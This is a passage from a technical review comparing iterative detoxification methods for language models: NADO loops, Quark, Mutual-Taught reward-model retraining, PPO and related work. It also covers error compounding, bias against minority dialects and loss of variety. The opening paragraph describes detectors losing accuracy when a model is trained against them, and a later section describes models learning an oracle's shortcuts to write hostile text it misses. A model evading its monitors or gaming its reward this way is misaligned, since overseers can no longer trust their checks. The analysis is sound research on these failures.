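A detector can become less accurate once a model trains against it. In these experiments, new probes trained on the resulting model stayed accurate when the training signal came from a probe. Surprisingly, the largest loss of accuracy followed training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that ranking replies by a probe rewards the model for keeping the features the probe detects, but they didn't test this explanation.

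These results come from one training run per method and 100 test prompts. The drop from 0.23 to 0.11 is probably real, but the difference between 0.11 and 0.14 could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the text classifier was the better signal. Toxicity is visible in the text, so there is little reason to expect a probe to beat a text classifier there. Probes would be more useful for behaviour that the text doesn't reveal, such as deliberate deception.

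Probes can also reduce the labelling needed for preference training. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes training a probe on 500 examples and using it to label up to 50,000. In a loop, the program could train a new probe in each round. Wehner and Fritz sampled their pairs only once, from the original model, so their results cover a single round.

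### Retraining the reward model

A reward model scores how good a reply is, and developers usually train it on pairs of replies that people have ranked. If it stays fixed while the language model changes, the replies it scores become less like its training data. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by updating the two models in turn.

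The main model writes five replies to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The program labels the shortest reply with an above-average score as preferred, to discourage needless length, and the lowest-scoring reply as rejected. It trains the main model on these pairs with DPO, using the previous round's model as the reference instead of the original. To update the reward model, the program collects the main model's replies to another set of prompts before and after the main model's update. It labels each newer reply as better than the older one, and no human or outside model checks the label.

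Many of these labels must be wrong. In one test, the existing reward model scored the updated model's reply above its predecessor's in 63.5% of comparisons, so by that measure over a third of the newer replies were no better than the older ones. Shi and colleagues discard a pair if the existing reward model scores the newer reply lower by more than one standard deviation. They also mix in pairs that the starting reward model labelled, so that the new reward model retains what it learned earlier.

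A test of the method on general helpfulness started with Llama 3 8B Instruct and about 60,000 prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1% after two updates of the main model. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%.

The retrained reward model may not account for all of that gap, because the method also picks the best of several saved versions of the main model. A more direct test used each successive reward model to train a different model, Mistral 7B, for one round. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 42.0% with the original reward model and 46.8% with the final one, so retraining did improve the training signal.

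It's less clear that the method would help with toxicity. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the average score rose from 84.7 to 87.0, but nearly all the gain came from the reasoning score. The safety score fell from 87.8 to 85.1 after the first update and then returned to 87.8.

The labels are also circular. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives low scores to any mention of a minority group. The main model learns to avoid such mentions, and the program labels its new replies as better, which reinforces the error in the next reward model. The filter wouldn't catch this, because the existing reward model also scores the new replies higher. The NADO loop retrains its guide too, but the oracle labels the new samples by an unchanged standard, so the loop can repeat the oracle's errors in every round without reinforcing them in the oracle.

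Shi and colleagues limit the damage by ending training if the best new version beats the previous model in fewer than 60% of comparisons. In a test with four smaller updates, the AlpacaEval win rate rose to 44.9% in the third round and fell to 40.3% in the fourth. The fourth version won only 57.7% of the reward model's comparisons, so the stopping rule detected the decline. This is evidence that an internal check can work, though it's a single case and the reward model performs the check itself.

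### Fine-tuning on clean or corrected samples

A simpler approach is to fine-tune a model only on its clean samples. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) had models generate roughly 100,000 documents. They kept the half with the lowest Perspective toxicity scores and fine-tuned each model on its own half with the ordinary loss. In the best version, they also split the cleanest documents in two and used the first halves as prompts for more text.

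After a model with 1.3 billion parameters was fine-tuned on its own text, its chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 fell from 59% to 37%. Fine-tuning on three times as much filtered web text lowered it only to 43%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's own text is more efficient training data because it covers what the model is likely to write. General ability was almost unchanged, but perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.2 to 11.2.

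The method helped much less with toxic prompts, where the chance fell only from 90% to 77%. This supports Meng and colleagues' objection that clean text doesn't teach a model how to respond to a toxic prompt. The method was also less effective on larger models. The smallest, with 126 million parameters, improved by 27 percentage points and the largest, with 530 billion, by 16. Training the largest model for longer gained another four points, but its average accuracy on other tasks then fell 5.8 points below the original's, rather than 2.0.

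On non-toxic prompts, this method cut the chance of toxic output from 51% to 26%, while Quark cut a similar starting figure to 3.5%. The comparison is rough because Quark used a different model, trained on prompts from the benchmark and ran 16 rounds instead of one. But Lu and colleagues also tested a version of Quark that had no reward tokens and trained only on the cleanest fifth of the samples. It reached 14.6% on their validation prompts, against 3.5% for the full method. So repeated rounds probably don't explain the whole difference, and keeping and labelling the toxic samples seems to help.

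Another way to use toxic samples is to correct them. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, the model reviews its own output and lists 50 words or phrases that often signal toxicity. When one of these appears in later output, the model checks whether the sentence is toxic and, if so, rewrites it. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewritten sentence to the original.

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this cut the share of toxic replies to ToxiGen prompts from 39.5% to 20.0%, while its MMLU score stayed at about 47.5%. Training on ParaDetox, a dataset of corrections written by people, cut the share to 27.8%. Perspective scored the replies but wasn't used in training, so the model couldn't learn that classifier's errors. This makes the result more convincing than if the same classifier had been used for both training and scoring. However, a model can't correct toxicity that it doesn't recognise.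 The correction process repeats within each text, but the experiment included only one round of training.

### Online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning follows the same outline with very short rounds. The program samples a batch of texts, scores them, makes a few updates and samples again. PPO, the method that Lu and colleagues compared with Quark, also trains a value model, which predicts the final score of an unfinished text, much as the guide does. But PPO uses this prediction only to judge the tokens that the model actually wrote, by comparing the text's final score with the predicted one.

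After the first update in a round, the samples no longer come from exactly the model in training. PPO limits the resulting error by maximising

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the program sampled it, and $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the text turned out than expected. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.30 when sampled. Once its probability reaches 0.36, $\rho$ is 1.2, and raising the probability further brings no benefit until the program draws new samples.

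In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how one sample affects later rounds by changing the model's weights and therefore the samples it generates next. In a simulated moon-landing task, some samples that seemed harmful to the next update helped several rounds later. A filter that accounted for these delayed effects improved PPO on control tasks and toxicity reduction.

Liu and colleagues also found that most of the delayed effect comes through the weights. In two simulated movement tasks, they could predict the effect of removing data about equally well whether or not they accounted for the change in later samples. Those tests covered only two rounds, so the changed samples could matter more over a longer run.

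The score usually comes from a fixed reward model. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025), the reward model explained 85% of the variation in validation scores, and the researchers then froze it for a few thousand updates. They note that it could be retrained as the main model changes, but they kept it fixed for simplicity. Freezing avoids the circular labels of Mutual-Taught, but the reward model may become less accurate as the generated text moves away from its training data.

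### How the designs differ

The table compares what each method samples and how it uses the result. "Rounds" refers to the main published test.

| Method | Samples | What trains on them | Signal for the main model | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NADO loop | Continuations by the current model | The guide | Target probabilities for every token, plus a training corpus | 5 |
| Quark | Continuations after the best reward token | The main model | Ranked samples, with a penalty for leaving the original model | 16 |
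| Probe preference training | Five replies per prompt by the original model | The probe and the main model | Pairs ranked by the probe | 1 |
| Mutual-Taught | Five replies per prompt by the current model | The reward model and the main model | Pairs ranked by the latest reward model | 2 |
| Clean self-written text | Documents by the original model | The main model | The cleaner half of the documents | 1 |
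| Self-correction | Toxic sentences and their rewrites | The main model | Pairs of original and rewritten sentences | 1 |
| PPO | Continuations by the current model | The value model and the main model | Scores compared with the value model's predictions | Many, very short |

Training the main model on its own samples is simpler, since most of these methods need only a classifier and a standard loss. But it limits the training data to text the model generates. The NADO loop can train on any corpus while the guide supplies the toxicity signal, so it could train Llama-7B to classify abusive comments without making the model more abusive. Quark doesn't include training on a separate corpus, although a developer could add a loss term for one.

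The published results don't show which design reduces toxicity most. Quark's figures are for GPT-2 Large on non-toxic prompts, with 25 attempts per prompt, while the NADO loop's figures are for larger models, partly on hateful prompts, with one attempt per prompt. Meng and colleagues didn't compare their loop with Quark or PPO. PPO's result on GPT-2 Large suggests that it would have been a much stronger baseline than the simple reinforcement learning method they used. A direct test would use the same starting model, prompts and number of samples for every method, and score the results with a classifier that none of them had used in training.

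## Why the loop is repeated and how rounds are scheduled

In theory, one round is enough. Under a hard constraint, the target distribution contains no toxic text. If the guide were exact and the model matched its target completely, every text it generated would pass the oracle. The satisfaction probability $R$ would then be 1 after every opening, and a second round would change nothing because its target would equal the current model.

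In practice, the guide only estimates $R$. When Meng and colleagues steered Llama-7B with a trained guide, 14.4% of its ToxiGen continuations were still toxic, so a model that copied the steered model perfectly would produce toxic continuations at the same rate.

Fine-tuning also moves the model only part of the way to the target. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) found this with a much simpler loop in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*. They trained a network to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, using the rule that in "A but B", B usually determines the sentiment of the whole sentence. They corrected the network's predictions with the rule and trained the network to imitate the corrected versions. Even after training, correcting the network's predictions with the rule generally improved them.

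The training corpus also pulls the model away from its target. In the earlier "Our new manager is" example, the target probability of "useless" was 3%, but a corpus full of insults kept the model's probability at 8% with $\lambda = 5$.

Finally, $R$ changes when the model changes. At first, the oracle accepted 10% of the texts that continued with "useless". If the updated model finishes such texts more politely, the oracle might accept 40%. The correct target for "useless" would then be about 3.4%, but an old guide that still predicted 10% would set it at 0.9%, and the model would lose harmless sentences for no benefit.

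### A fixed target and a refreshed one

Suppose that 20% of a model's texts are toxic, that the target keeps a quarter of the toxic share because of the guide's errors, and that each round moves the model 40% of the way to the target. If the program computes the target once, at the start, it aims for 5% in every round. If it computes a new target each time, it aims for a quarter of whatever toxicity is left. After $n$ rounds, the toxic shares in percent are

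$$\text{fixed: } 5 + 15 \times 0.6^n \qquad\qquad \text{refreshed: } 20 \times 0.7^n$$

| Rounds | Fixed target | Refreshed target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 0.6% |

Refreshing the target lets toxicity keep falling, whereas a fixed target prevents it from ever going below 5%. The advantage of refreshing is small in the first two rounds.

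The example overstates the benefit of later rounds. It assumes that every new guide is as good as the first, even though toxic samples become rarer and their labels less reliable, and the guide's mistakes can compound just as its improvements can. It also leaves out the effect of the corpus. If the program refreshes the target in the manager example and the guide's estimates stay the same, the probability of "useless" falls from 7.8% after the first round to 5.2% and then 4.5%, and levels off at about 4.2%, where the corpus raises it as much as the guide lowers it. Refreshing the target still helps, but it can't remove toxicity that the model keeps learning through the ordinary training loss.

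### The link to expectation-maximisation

The loop resembles expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting a model when some relevant values are hidden. The expectation step uses the current model to estimate the hidden values, and the maximisation step refits the model to those estimates. A better model gives better estimates, so EM alternates between the steps until the results barely change.

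*Expectation Maximization and Posterior Constraints* (Ganchev, Taskar and Gama, 2007) added constraints to expectation maximisation. *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (2012) describes posterior regularisation as replacing the ordinary expectation step with finding the permitted distribution closest to the model's. In the NADO loop, sampling and training the guide correspond to the expectation step, and fine-tuning corresponds to the maximisation step. The two steps have to alternate because the closest permitted distribution depends on the model, and the model's next update depends on that distribution.

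The guarantee that no round makes the objective worse depends on both steps reducing the same quantity. The NADO loop would have no such guarantee even with an exact guide, because it minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ to find the target and $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ to train the model. If training on the hard target in the manager example left "friendly" at 0.87, "strict" at 0.10 and "useless" at 0.03, the training penalty would fall from 0.254 to 0.164, but $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ would rise from 0.140 to 0.221 because the model had almost dropped a harmless word.

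Hu and colleagues drew the same comparison with EM, and they rebuilt their target for every small batch of training examples. This worked much better than training the network normally and applying the rules once at the end. They also relied less on the target early in training, when the network's predictions were still poor. The weight on imitating the target was

$$\pi_t = \min(\pi_0,\, 1 - \alpha^t)$$

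and the true labels got the remaining weight, $1 - \pi_t$. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and a high enough cap $\pi_0$, the weight on the target starts at 0 and reaches 0.41 after five updates. Meng and colleagues report a single value of $\lambda$ for all five rounds. A pretrained language model starts out much better than an untrained network, so a gradual increase may matter less here, but they didn't test one.

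In *Position*, a paper on making a model's answers consistent with each other, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) note that most earlier work stops after one round of sampling answers, keeping those that satisfy the constraint and fine-tuning the model on them. Repeating this round would be "hard" EM, in which the expectation step selects individual samples instead of adjusting the probabilities of all possible texts.

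### Five rounds on Llama-7B

Meng and colleagues' main evidence for repeating the loop is their detoxification test. The table shows the average Perspective score on RealToxicityPrompts and the share of toxic continuations on ToxiGen.

| Method | Perspective score | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.315 | 23.0% |
| Guide used during generation | 0.289 | 14.4% |
| Five sequential rounds | 0.259 | 11.0% |
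| Five parallel rounds | 0.261 | 10.9% |

The paper concludes that repetition made the estimated target more accurate. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition, because the loop also fine-tunes the model, while the steered model is neither fine-tuned nor put through repeated rounds. The appendix describes the guide's size, the learning rates and the data preparation, but it gives no results for a single round or between rounds. The paper also does not report how accurate the guide was in each round.

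The guides may also have had different training data. According to the paper, the steering guide was trained on 32 samples for each prompt in the test sets, while the loop used 50,000 separate prompts. If so, the loop had far more data, but the steering guide had the advantage of being trained on the test prompts.

The figures still give some indirect evidence that refreshing the target helps. Steering the original model with the first guide means sampling from the first target, so a model trained to imitate that target for any number of rounds should end up near 14.4%, or higher if the corpus pulls the model back. The loop reached 11.0%, which is 3.4 points lower, a gap of about five standard errors. Later targets therefore seem to have been better than the first. This could be because they started from a cleaner model, or simply because the later guides had been trained on more data, since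 each guide started from the previous round's weights.

The ToxiGen figures are also consistent with the simple example. The first guide kept 63% of the toxic share. If every later guide did the same, a model that moved 37% of the way to its target in each round would go from 23.0% to 11.0% in five rounds. After one round it would still be at 19.8%, well above the steered model. The 37% can be chosen to match the five-round result, so this is only a prediction, but a published figure for the first round would test it.

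On Falcon-7B, however, the loop's most effective version was only 0.2 points less toxic than steering in the test with mixed toxic and general text. That difference is well within chance, so there is no sign that refreshed targets reduced toxicity further on this model.

A direct test would compare three runs with the same prompts and the same number of training steps. The first would do one long round, the second would do five rounds with the first target throughout, and the third would refresh the target each round.

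### Clearer tests of repetition

Lu and colleagues came closer to such a test with Quark, which trains the main model on its own ranked samples. Normally the current model generates new samples in each of 16 rounds. In one variant, the original model generated all the samples. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 0.183 for this variant on the validation prompts, compared with 0.035 for the normal version. Perplexity was almost the same, at 12.5 and 12.7. Both versions fine-tuned the model, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the gap.

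Lu and colleagues also varied how often the program sampled while keeping training at 8,000 steps. More frequent sampling gave lower toxicity and more varied text. Perplexity fell at first and then rose as the model moved further from the original. This test does not isolate the effect of sampling frequency, because each round of sampling also adds another 85,000 texts to the pool. Some of the benefit may come from having more data, and they suggest that a larger pool reduces overfitting.

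Drawing fresh samples from the current model after random reward tokens reduced toxicity only slightly more than using the original model's samples. The most toxic of 25 texts scored 0.286 on average with the current model's samples and 0.291 with the original's. Quark therefore gains from sampling cleaner and cleaner text, which it then learns to imitate.

Lu and colleagues' experiments are therefore strong evidence for resampling when the main model learns directly from its samples, but weaker evidence for the NADO loop, where the samples train only the guide. Cleaner samples don't help the guide in the way they help Quark, because the guide also needs toxic samples to learn from.

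Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated only the training of the guide and left the language model frozen. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, they trained a guide to predict a reward model's score for an unfinished text, used it to steer the language model, then retrained it on the steered samples and repeated the process. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the average reward was 2.82 after one round and 3.15 after three, with most of the gain in the second round. On summaries, repetition raised the reward only from 4.25 to 4.30. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and the scores, so part of the gain could come from fitting its quirks.

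Liu and colleagues explain the improvement by noting that the first guide learns only from texts the unsteered model writes. Steering then leads the model to openings that were rare in those texts, where the guide's predictions are poor. *MAVIS* (2025) also uses the steered model to generate data for the next round, and continues training the existing guide instead of starting a new one.

This procedure wouldn't work unchanged for a NADO guide with a hard constraint. If the first guide were exact, every steered sample would be acceptable, and a guide trained on those samples would predict 1 everywhere. Applied to the frozen original model, it would not steer, and the toxicity would return. Liu and colleagues avoid this because their rewards are graded, so even a well-steered model can score lower after a bad opening. The NADO loop avoids it by fine-tuning the model, so the new guide only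 has to correct a model whose weights already contain the earlier corrections.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) also reports that repeated training helped. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model. If the reward model stays fixed, the language model can learn to score higher without getting better. Wolf and colleagues collected new comparisons in each of four rounds, using a much larger reward model in place of human raters, and ran most versions eight times. The small reward models came closer to the large one's judgements over the rounds, but for most versions the gains shrank after the third round.

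The best versions trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. A NADO guide can't simply be trained this way, because it needs samples from the current model.

When the supply of prompts is limited, adding rounds leaves fewer prompts to train each round's guide. In Meng and colleagues' test, each guide trained on a fifth of the prompts. If each had started from scratch, its random sampling errors would have been about 2.2 times as large as those of one guide trained on all the prompts. Starting from the previous guide's weights recovers some of the information from earlier prompts, but it also carries over some of what that guide learned about an older model.

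### Running the steps in sequence or in parallel

In the sequential schedule, each step waits for the one before it to finish. The guide is up to date when fine-tuning starts, but while one step runs, the other two are idle.

The parallel schedule runs all three steps at the same time, each with the latest results available when the round begins. While the program fine-tunes the model against the existing target, it also trains the next guide on the previous batch of samples and has the current model write a new batch. If every step takes one unit of time, the schedule fills up like this:

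| Time | Who writes samples | Whose samples the guide trains on | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original model | – | – |
| 2 | Original model | Original model | – |
| 3 | Original model | Original model | Model 1 |
| 4 | Model 1 | Original model | Model 2 |
| 5 | Model 2 | Model 1 | Model 3 |
| 6 | Model 3 | Model 2 | Model 4 |

At time 6, the program fine-tunes model 3 with the guide from time 5, which learned from model 1's samples. This matches the round numbers in Meng and colleagues' description. Once the schedule is full, each guide learns from samples generated by the model from two rounds earlier.

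Meng and colleagues report a threefold speed-up when the steps take equal time, which they achieved by adjusting the number of samples and the number of passes over the data for both models. When the steps take different amounts of time, a round takes as long as the slowest step. For example, if sampling took six hours, training the guide two and fine-tuning four, a round would take six hours instead of twelve, only a twofold speed-up.

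The first fine-tuning step also has to wait for a guide, so $n$ parallel rounds take $n + 2$ units of time, compared with $3n$ for sequential rounds. Five rounds therefore take 7 units instead of 15, a speed-up of about 2.1, which approaches 3 only in longer runs. The total amount of computation stays the same, and the three steps need separate hardware to run at full speed. A developer who could use all of that hardware for one step at a time would gain less from running the steps in parallel.

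The lag should reduce the progress made in each round. In the example that starts at 20% toxicity, a target based entirely on the model of two rounds earlier would leave 4.8% after five full rounds, compared with 3.4% without the lag. Parallel rounds still reduce toxicity faster overall because each is much shorter. Seven of them take 9 units of time and bring toxicity down to 2.9%, while five sequential rounds take 15 units to reach 3.4%. The figures with the lag are pessimistic, because the program can multiply the current model's probabilities by the older guide's estimates, so that only half of the target is out of date.

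In the Llama-7B test, the two schedules gave almost identical results, and the differences were far too small to distinguish from chance. The lag apparently did little harm to detoxification over five rounds, but it may have done harm that the test couldn't detect. An old guide tends to underestimate how often the improved model will finish a risky opening acceptably, so it suppresses more harmless text than necessary. The comparison measured only toxicity, and the later tests of general ability used only the parallel schedule.

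A developer could reduce the lag with importance weights, which correct each sample for the difference between the current model and the one that generated it. The weights should be manageable because only one round separates the two models. Fine-tuning would still use a guide that is one round behind, because the model changes while the guide trains.

### When older or outside samples work better

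Fresh samples aren't always the best training data. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained three models in two rounds on pairs of better and worse replies. In each round, the replies came either from the model being trained or from an existing dataset written by other models. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

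| Training data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| One round, existing replies | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| One round, own replies | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Existing replies, then existing replies | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Existing replies, then own replies | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama 3 learned much more from its own replies than from existing ones. Zephyr did better with existing replies at first, but its own were far more useful in the second round. Phi-2 got worse when it trained on its own replies, although the differences are small. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and benefits from its own high-quality replies only later. A weak model may rarely write a good reply, so it learns little from the better of two poor ones.

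This is a good reason not to assume that methods such as Quark should use only the model's own text from the start. Lu and colleagues already allow Quark's first pool to come from an existing labelled dataset.

The finding applies less directly to the guide, which has to predict how the current model will finish a text. The main model in the NADO loop trains on a separate corpus, so a developer could choose varied text for fine-tuning and still have the current model generate every sample for the guide.

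## How errors and drift build up over rounds

Refreshing the target in every round lets toxicity keep falling, but it also lets the guide's mistakes build up. Suppose the guide wrongly marks down a harmless kind of text, such as friendly remarks about a religious minority, so that each new target contains 10% less of it than the current model writes. If the model moves 40% of the way to the target in each round, it keeps 96% of this text every time. After $n$ rounds, the shares left are

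$$\text{fixed: } 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6^n \qquad\qquad \text{refreshed: } 0.96^n$$

The table sets these beside the toxicity figures from the earlier example, which started at 20%.

| Rounds | Toxic text, fixed target | Toxic text, refreshed target | Harmless text left, fixed target | Harmless text left, refreshed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 14.0% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 3.4% | 91% | 82% |
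| 10 | 5.1% | 0.6% | 90% | 66% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 0.02% | 90% | 44% |

With a fixed target, toxicity never falls below 5% and the harmless text never falls below 90%. Refreshing the target lets both fall further, but the trade-off gets worse over successive rounds. The first round removes 6 percentage points of toxicity and 4 points of the harmless text, while the tenth removes only 0.2 points of toxicity and 2.8 points of the harmless text.

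The calculation ignores the rescaling that makes probabilities add up to 1. With rescaling, the harmless text would fall to about 81% relative to other acceptable text after five rounds, so this simplification matters little.

A more important assumption is that the guide repeats its mistake. If the oracle flags a particular tenth of these texts and the guide is exact, the loop removes that tenth and then stops removing texts, because the oracle accepts everything left. The loss continues only if the guide also marks down similar texts that the oracle would accept. This could easily happen because the guide has to generalise from similar openings and each guide starts from the previous one's weights. But later samples contain fewer of the flagged texts, so new guides might gradually unlearn the mistake. The 44% figure is a bad case, and the published results don't show how close the real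 loop comes to it.

### Harmless text about minorities and in dialect

Toxicity classifiers wrongly flag text about minorities more often than other text, so a loop that relies on them is likely to suppress text about these groups. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues measured this effect for a single step of detoxification. They removed every training document that Perspective scored above 0.05, trained a model on the rest, and compared its loss with that of a model trained on all the documents.

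The loss rose for all the groups compared, but most for marginalised ones. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, while the filtered model did worse on those about women. Of the ethnic groups compared, the standard model predicted text about Hispanic Americans best, and filtering worsened predictions of this text most. Filtering also widened an existing gap between tweets in African-American English and tweets in white-aligned English. The standard model's loss was 5.53 per token on the former and 4.77 on the latter, which means it typically gave tokens in the African-American English tweets less than half the probability it gave tokens in the white-aligned ones.

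The same classifier can also hide the problem. When the filtered model continued tweets, Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 22% of prompts in African-American English, compared with 14% in white-aligned English. A loop that uses Perspective as its oracle would therefore keep penalising continuations of African-American English more heavily, even though human raters saw no clear difference between the two.

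A newer theoretical result shows how a biased selector can do more damage when selection repeats. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers institutions such as hospitals that train a model on its own outputs, keeping only those that resemble their limited local data. The paper represents the data by a bell curve, which is refitted in each round to everything collected so far, including the original data. If the selector always favours samples near one point, the variance shrinks towards zero. For example, if it keeps the half of the new samples closest to the average, and each round adds as many samples as the original data contained, about 23% of the variance remains after five rounds.

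Keeping the original data slows this loss but does not stop it. A toxicity threshold should do less damage than this selector, which rejects half the texts every time, because a threshold rejects fewer texts as the model improves. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of diversity by combining reference data from several institutions. For toxicity, a developer could test the oracle on harmless text from the groups and dialects it tends to flag and correct any wrong labels. The developer could then add such text to the general corpus, where the preserving regulariser limits how much the model changes.

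### The oracle's shortcuts

An oracle may also rely on superficial features, such as whether a text contains certain words. The model can then avoid those words and still write hostile remarks that the oracle labels non-toxic. Meng and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned with a poor oracle may learn the oracle's shortcuts, and they suggest training a better oracle first.

The oracle's quality matters more over repeated rounds. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a model that is retrained on its own generated data after an outside verifier discards implausible samples. For linear regression, they proved that the model's estimate eventually converges to the verifier's. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to.

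Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 12, and the model's estimate starts at 5. If the model's estimate moves 40% of the remaining distance towards 12 in each round, it becomes 7.8, 9.5, 10.5, 11.1 and 11.5. Its error falls from 5 to about 0.5 in the second and third rounds, then rises to 1.5 by the fifth, although every round is an improvement when measured against the verifier's estimate.

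The early gains can be large. Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images, filtered by a verifier. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, the digits degraded badly. A verifier can therefore add real information, but its bias sets the limit on long-run accuracy.

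The theorem doesn't cover the NADO loop, which trains the guide on rejected texts as well as accepted ones. But that loop also measures success only by the oracle's standard, so more rounds can't correct errors in that standard. Checking whether the model is still improving by any other standard requires a different classifier or human raters.

### Loss of variety

A model can also become less toxic by writing a narrower range of text. The clearest evidence comes from Quark, which sorts the model's samples into five groups by toxicity. Lu and colleagues tested several versions of it on validation prompts. In the table, toxicity is the chance that at least one of 25 texts is toxic, and variety is the number of different word pairs divided by the length of the text.

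| Version of Quark | Toxicity | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all five groups | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
| The same, without the KL penalty | 0.031 | 13.29 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the best group only | 0.014 | 21.92 | 0.43 |
| Best group only, without reward tokens | 0.146 | 14.19 | 0.77 |

Training only on the cleanest fifth of the samples more than halved toxicity, but it also cut variety almost in half and made the text much less fluent. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to those samples. Keeping all earlier samples in the pool didn't prevent the loss, which agrees with Qiao and colleagues' theory.

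The last row complicates this explanation. If a model trains only on the best group and always sees the same reward token, the token carries no information, so the last two versions should behave alike. Their results are very different, and the paper doesn't explain why. The experiment shows that low toxicity can come with a severe loss of variety, but it doesn't establish that training on the best group always causes that loss.

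The KL penalty made little difference at its normal strength. Removing it slightly lowered toxicity and slightly raised perplexity, while variety stayed the same. A version that used less computation by estimating the divergence only from the sampled tokens gave higher toxicity and perplexity than no penalty. Lu and colleagues attributed this to noise in the estimate. The NADO loop avoids that noise because it compares the full probability distributions at every position.

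The loop should also lose less variety than a method that imitates its own best samples, because the loop's target distribution keeps acceptable texts in their original proportions. Errors in the guide can still narrow the output, and so can the order of the arguments in the KL divergence used for training. Training on a varied corpus helps counter both effects.

### A reference model that moves with each round

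Preference training usually penalises a model for moving away from a reference model. Many developers replace the reference after each round with the model they have just trained. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed what happens when this continues. For a method closely related to DPO, the probability of a reply $y$ after the next round is

$$p_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; p_t(y)^{\alpha}\; p_0(y)^{1-\alpha}\; e^{\beta s_t(y)}$$

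Here $s_t(y)$ is the chance that people prefer $y$ to a sampled alternative, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the update. The reference is the original model $p_0$ when $\alpha = 0$ and the latest model when $\alpha = 1$.

Suppose a prompt has two replies that start out equally likely, people prefer the first 60% of the time, and $\beta = 2$. With a fixed reference, the first reply's probability rises to 55% and stays there. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it levels off at 60%. With a fully moving reference, it reaches 88% after ten rounds and more than 99.99% after fifty, even though people still prefer the other reply 40% of the time.

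Chen and colleagues proved that a fully moving reference leads to this collapse whenever preferences follow a consistent ranking in which stronger replies win by wider margins. Keeping some weight on the original model prevents complete collapse, but the result can still be very concentrated if $\alpha$ is close to 1 or the updates are strong. If preferences run in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, the model can oscillate forever. A single toxicity score always gives a consistent ranking, so collapse is the greater concern here.

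They also give a condition that guarantees the model settles on one stable result:

$$\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta m \,\|A\| < 1$$

where $m$ is the share of samples from the current model and $\|A\|$ measures how far the preferences are from even. In the two-reply example, $\|A\|$ is 0.1, so with only on-policy samples the condition holds for any $\alpha$ below 0.9. Simulations with human ratings of real replies agreed with the theory, but they only applied the update formula to sets of four replies and didn't train a language model.

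The target in the NADO loop is the current model's probability times the guide's estimate, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. But if the guide is accurate, its effect weakens as toxicity disappears, because nearly every remaining text has a satisfaction probability close to 1. The effect of a 60% preference, or of a mistake that the guide repeats, does not weaken in this way.

Experiments with real models also suggest that the moving reference is a source of drift. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small and medium-sized models a trait such as superstitious optimism, then trained them repeatedly on their own outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning, which restarted from the initial model each time, mostly preserved or weakened the trait. In tests where the models wrote free-form documents, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs.

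With DPO, the trait grew reliably when each round continued from the previous model and used it as the reference, but mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the initial model. Restarting changed both the starting weights and the reference, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. The set-up also favoured growth, because the program always labelled the newer model's replies as better. In the NADO loop, restarting from the original model with its original guide would stop mistakes from compounding, but it would bring back the limit that a fixed target puts on how far toxicity can fall.

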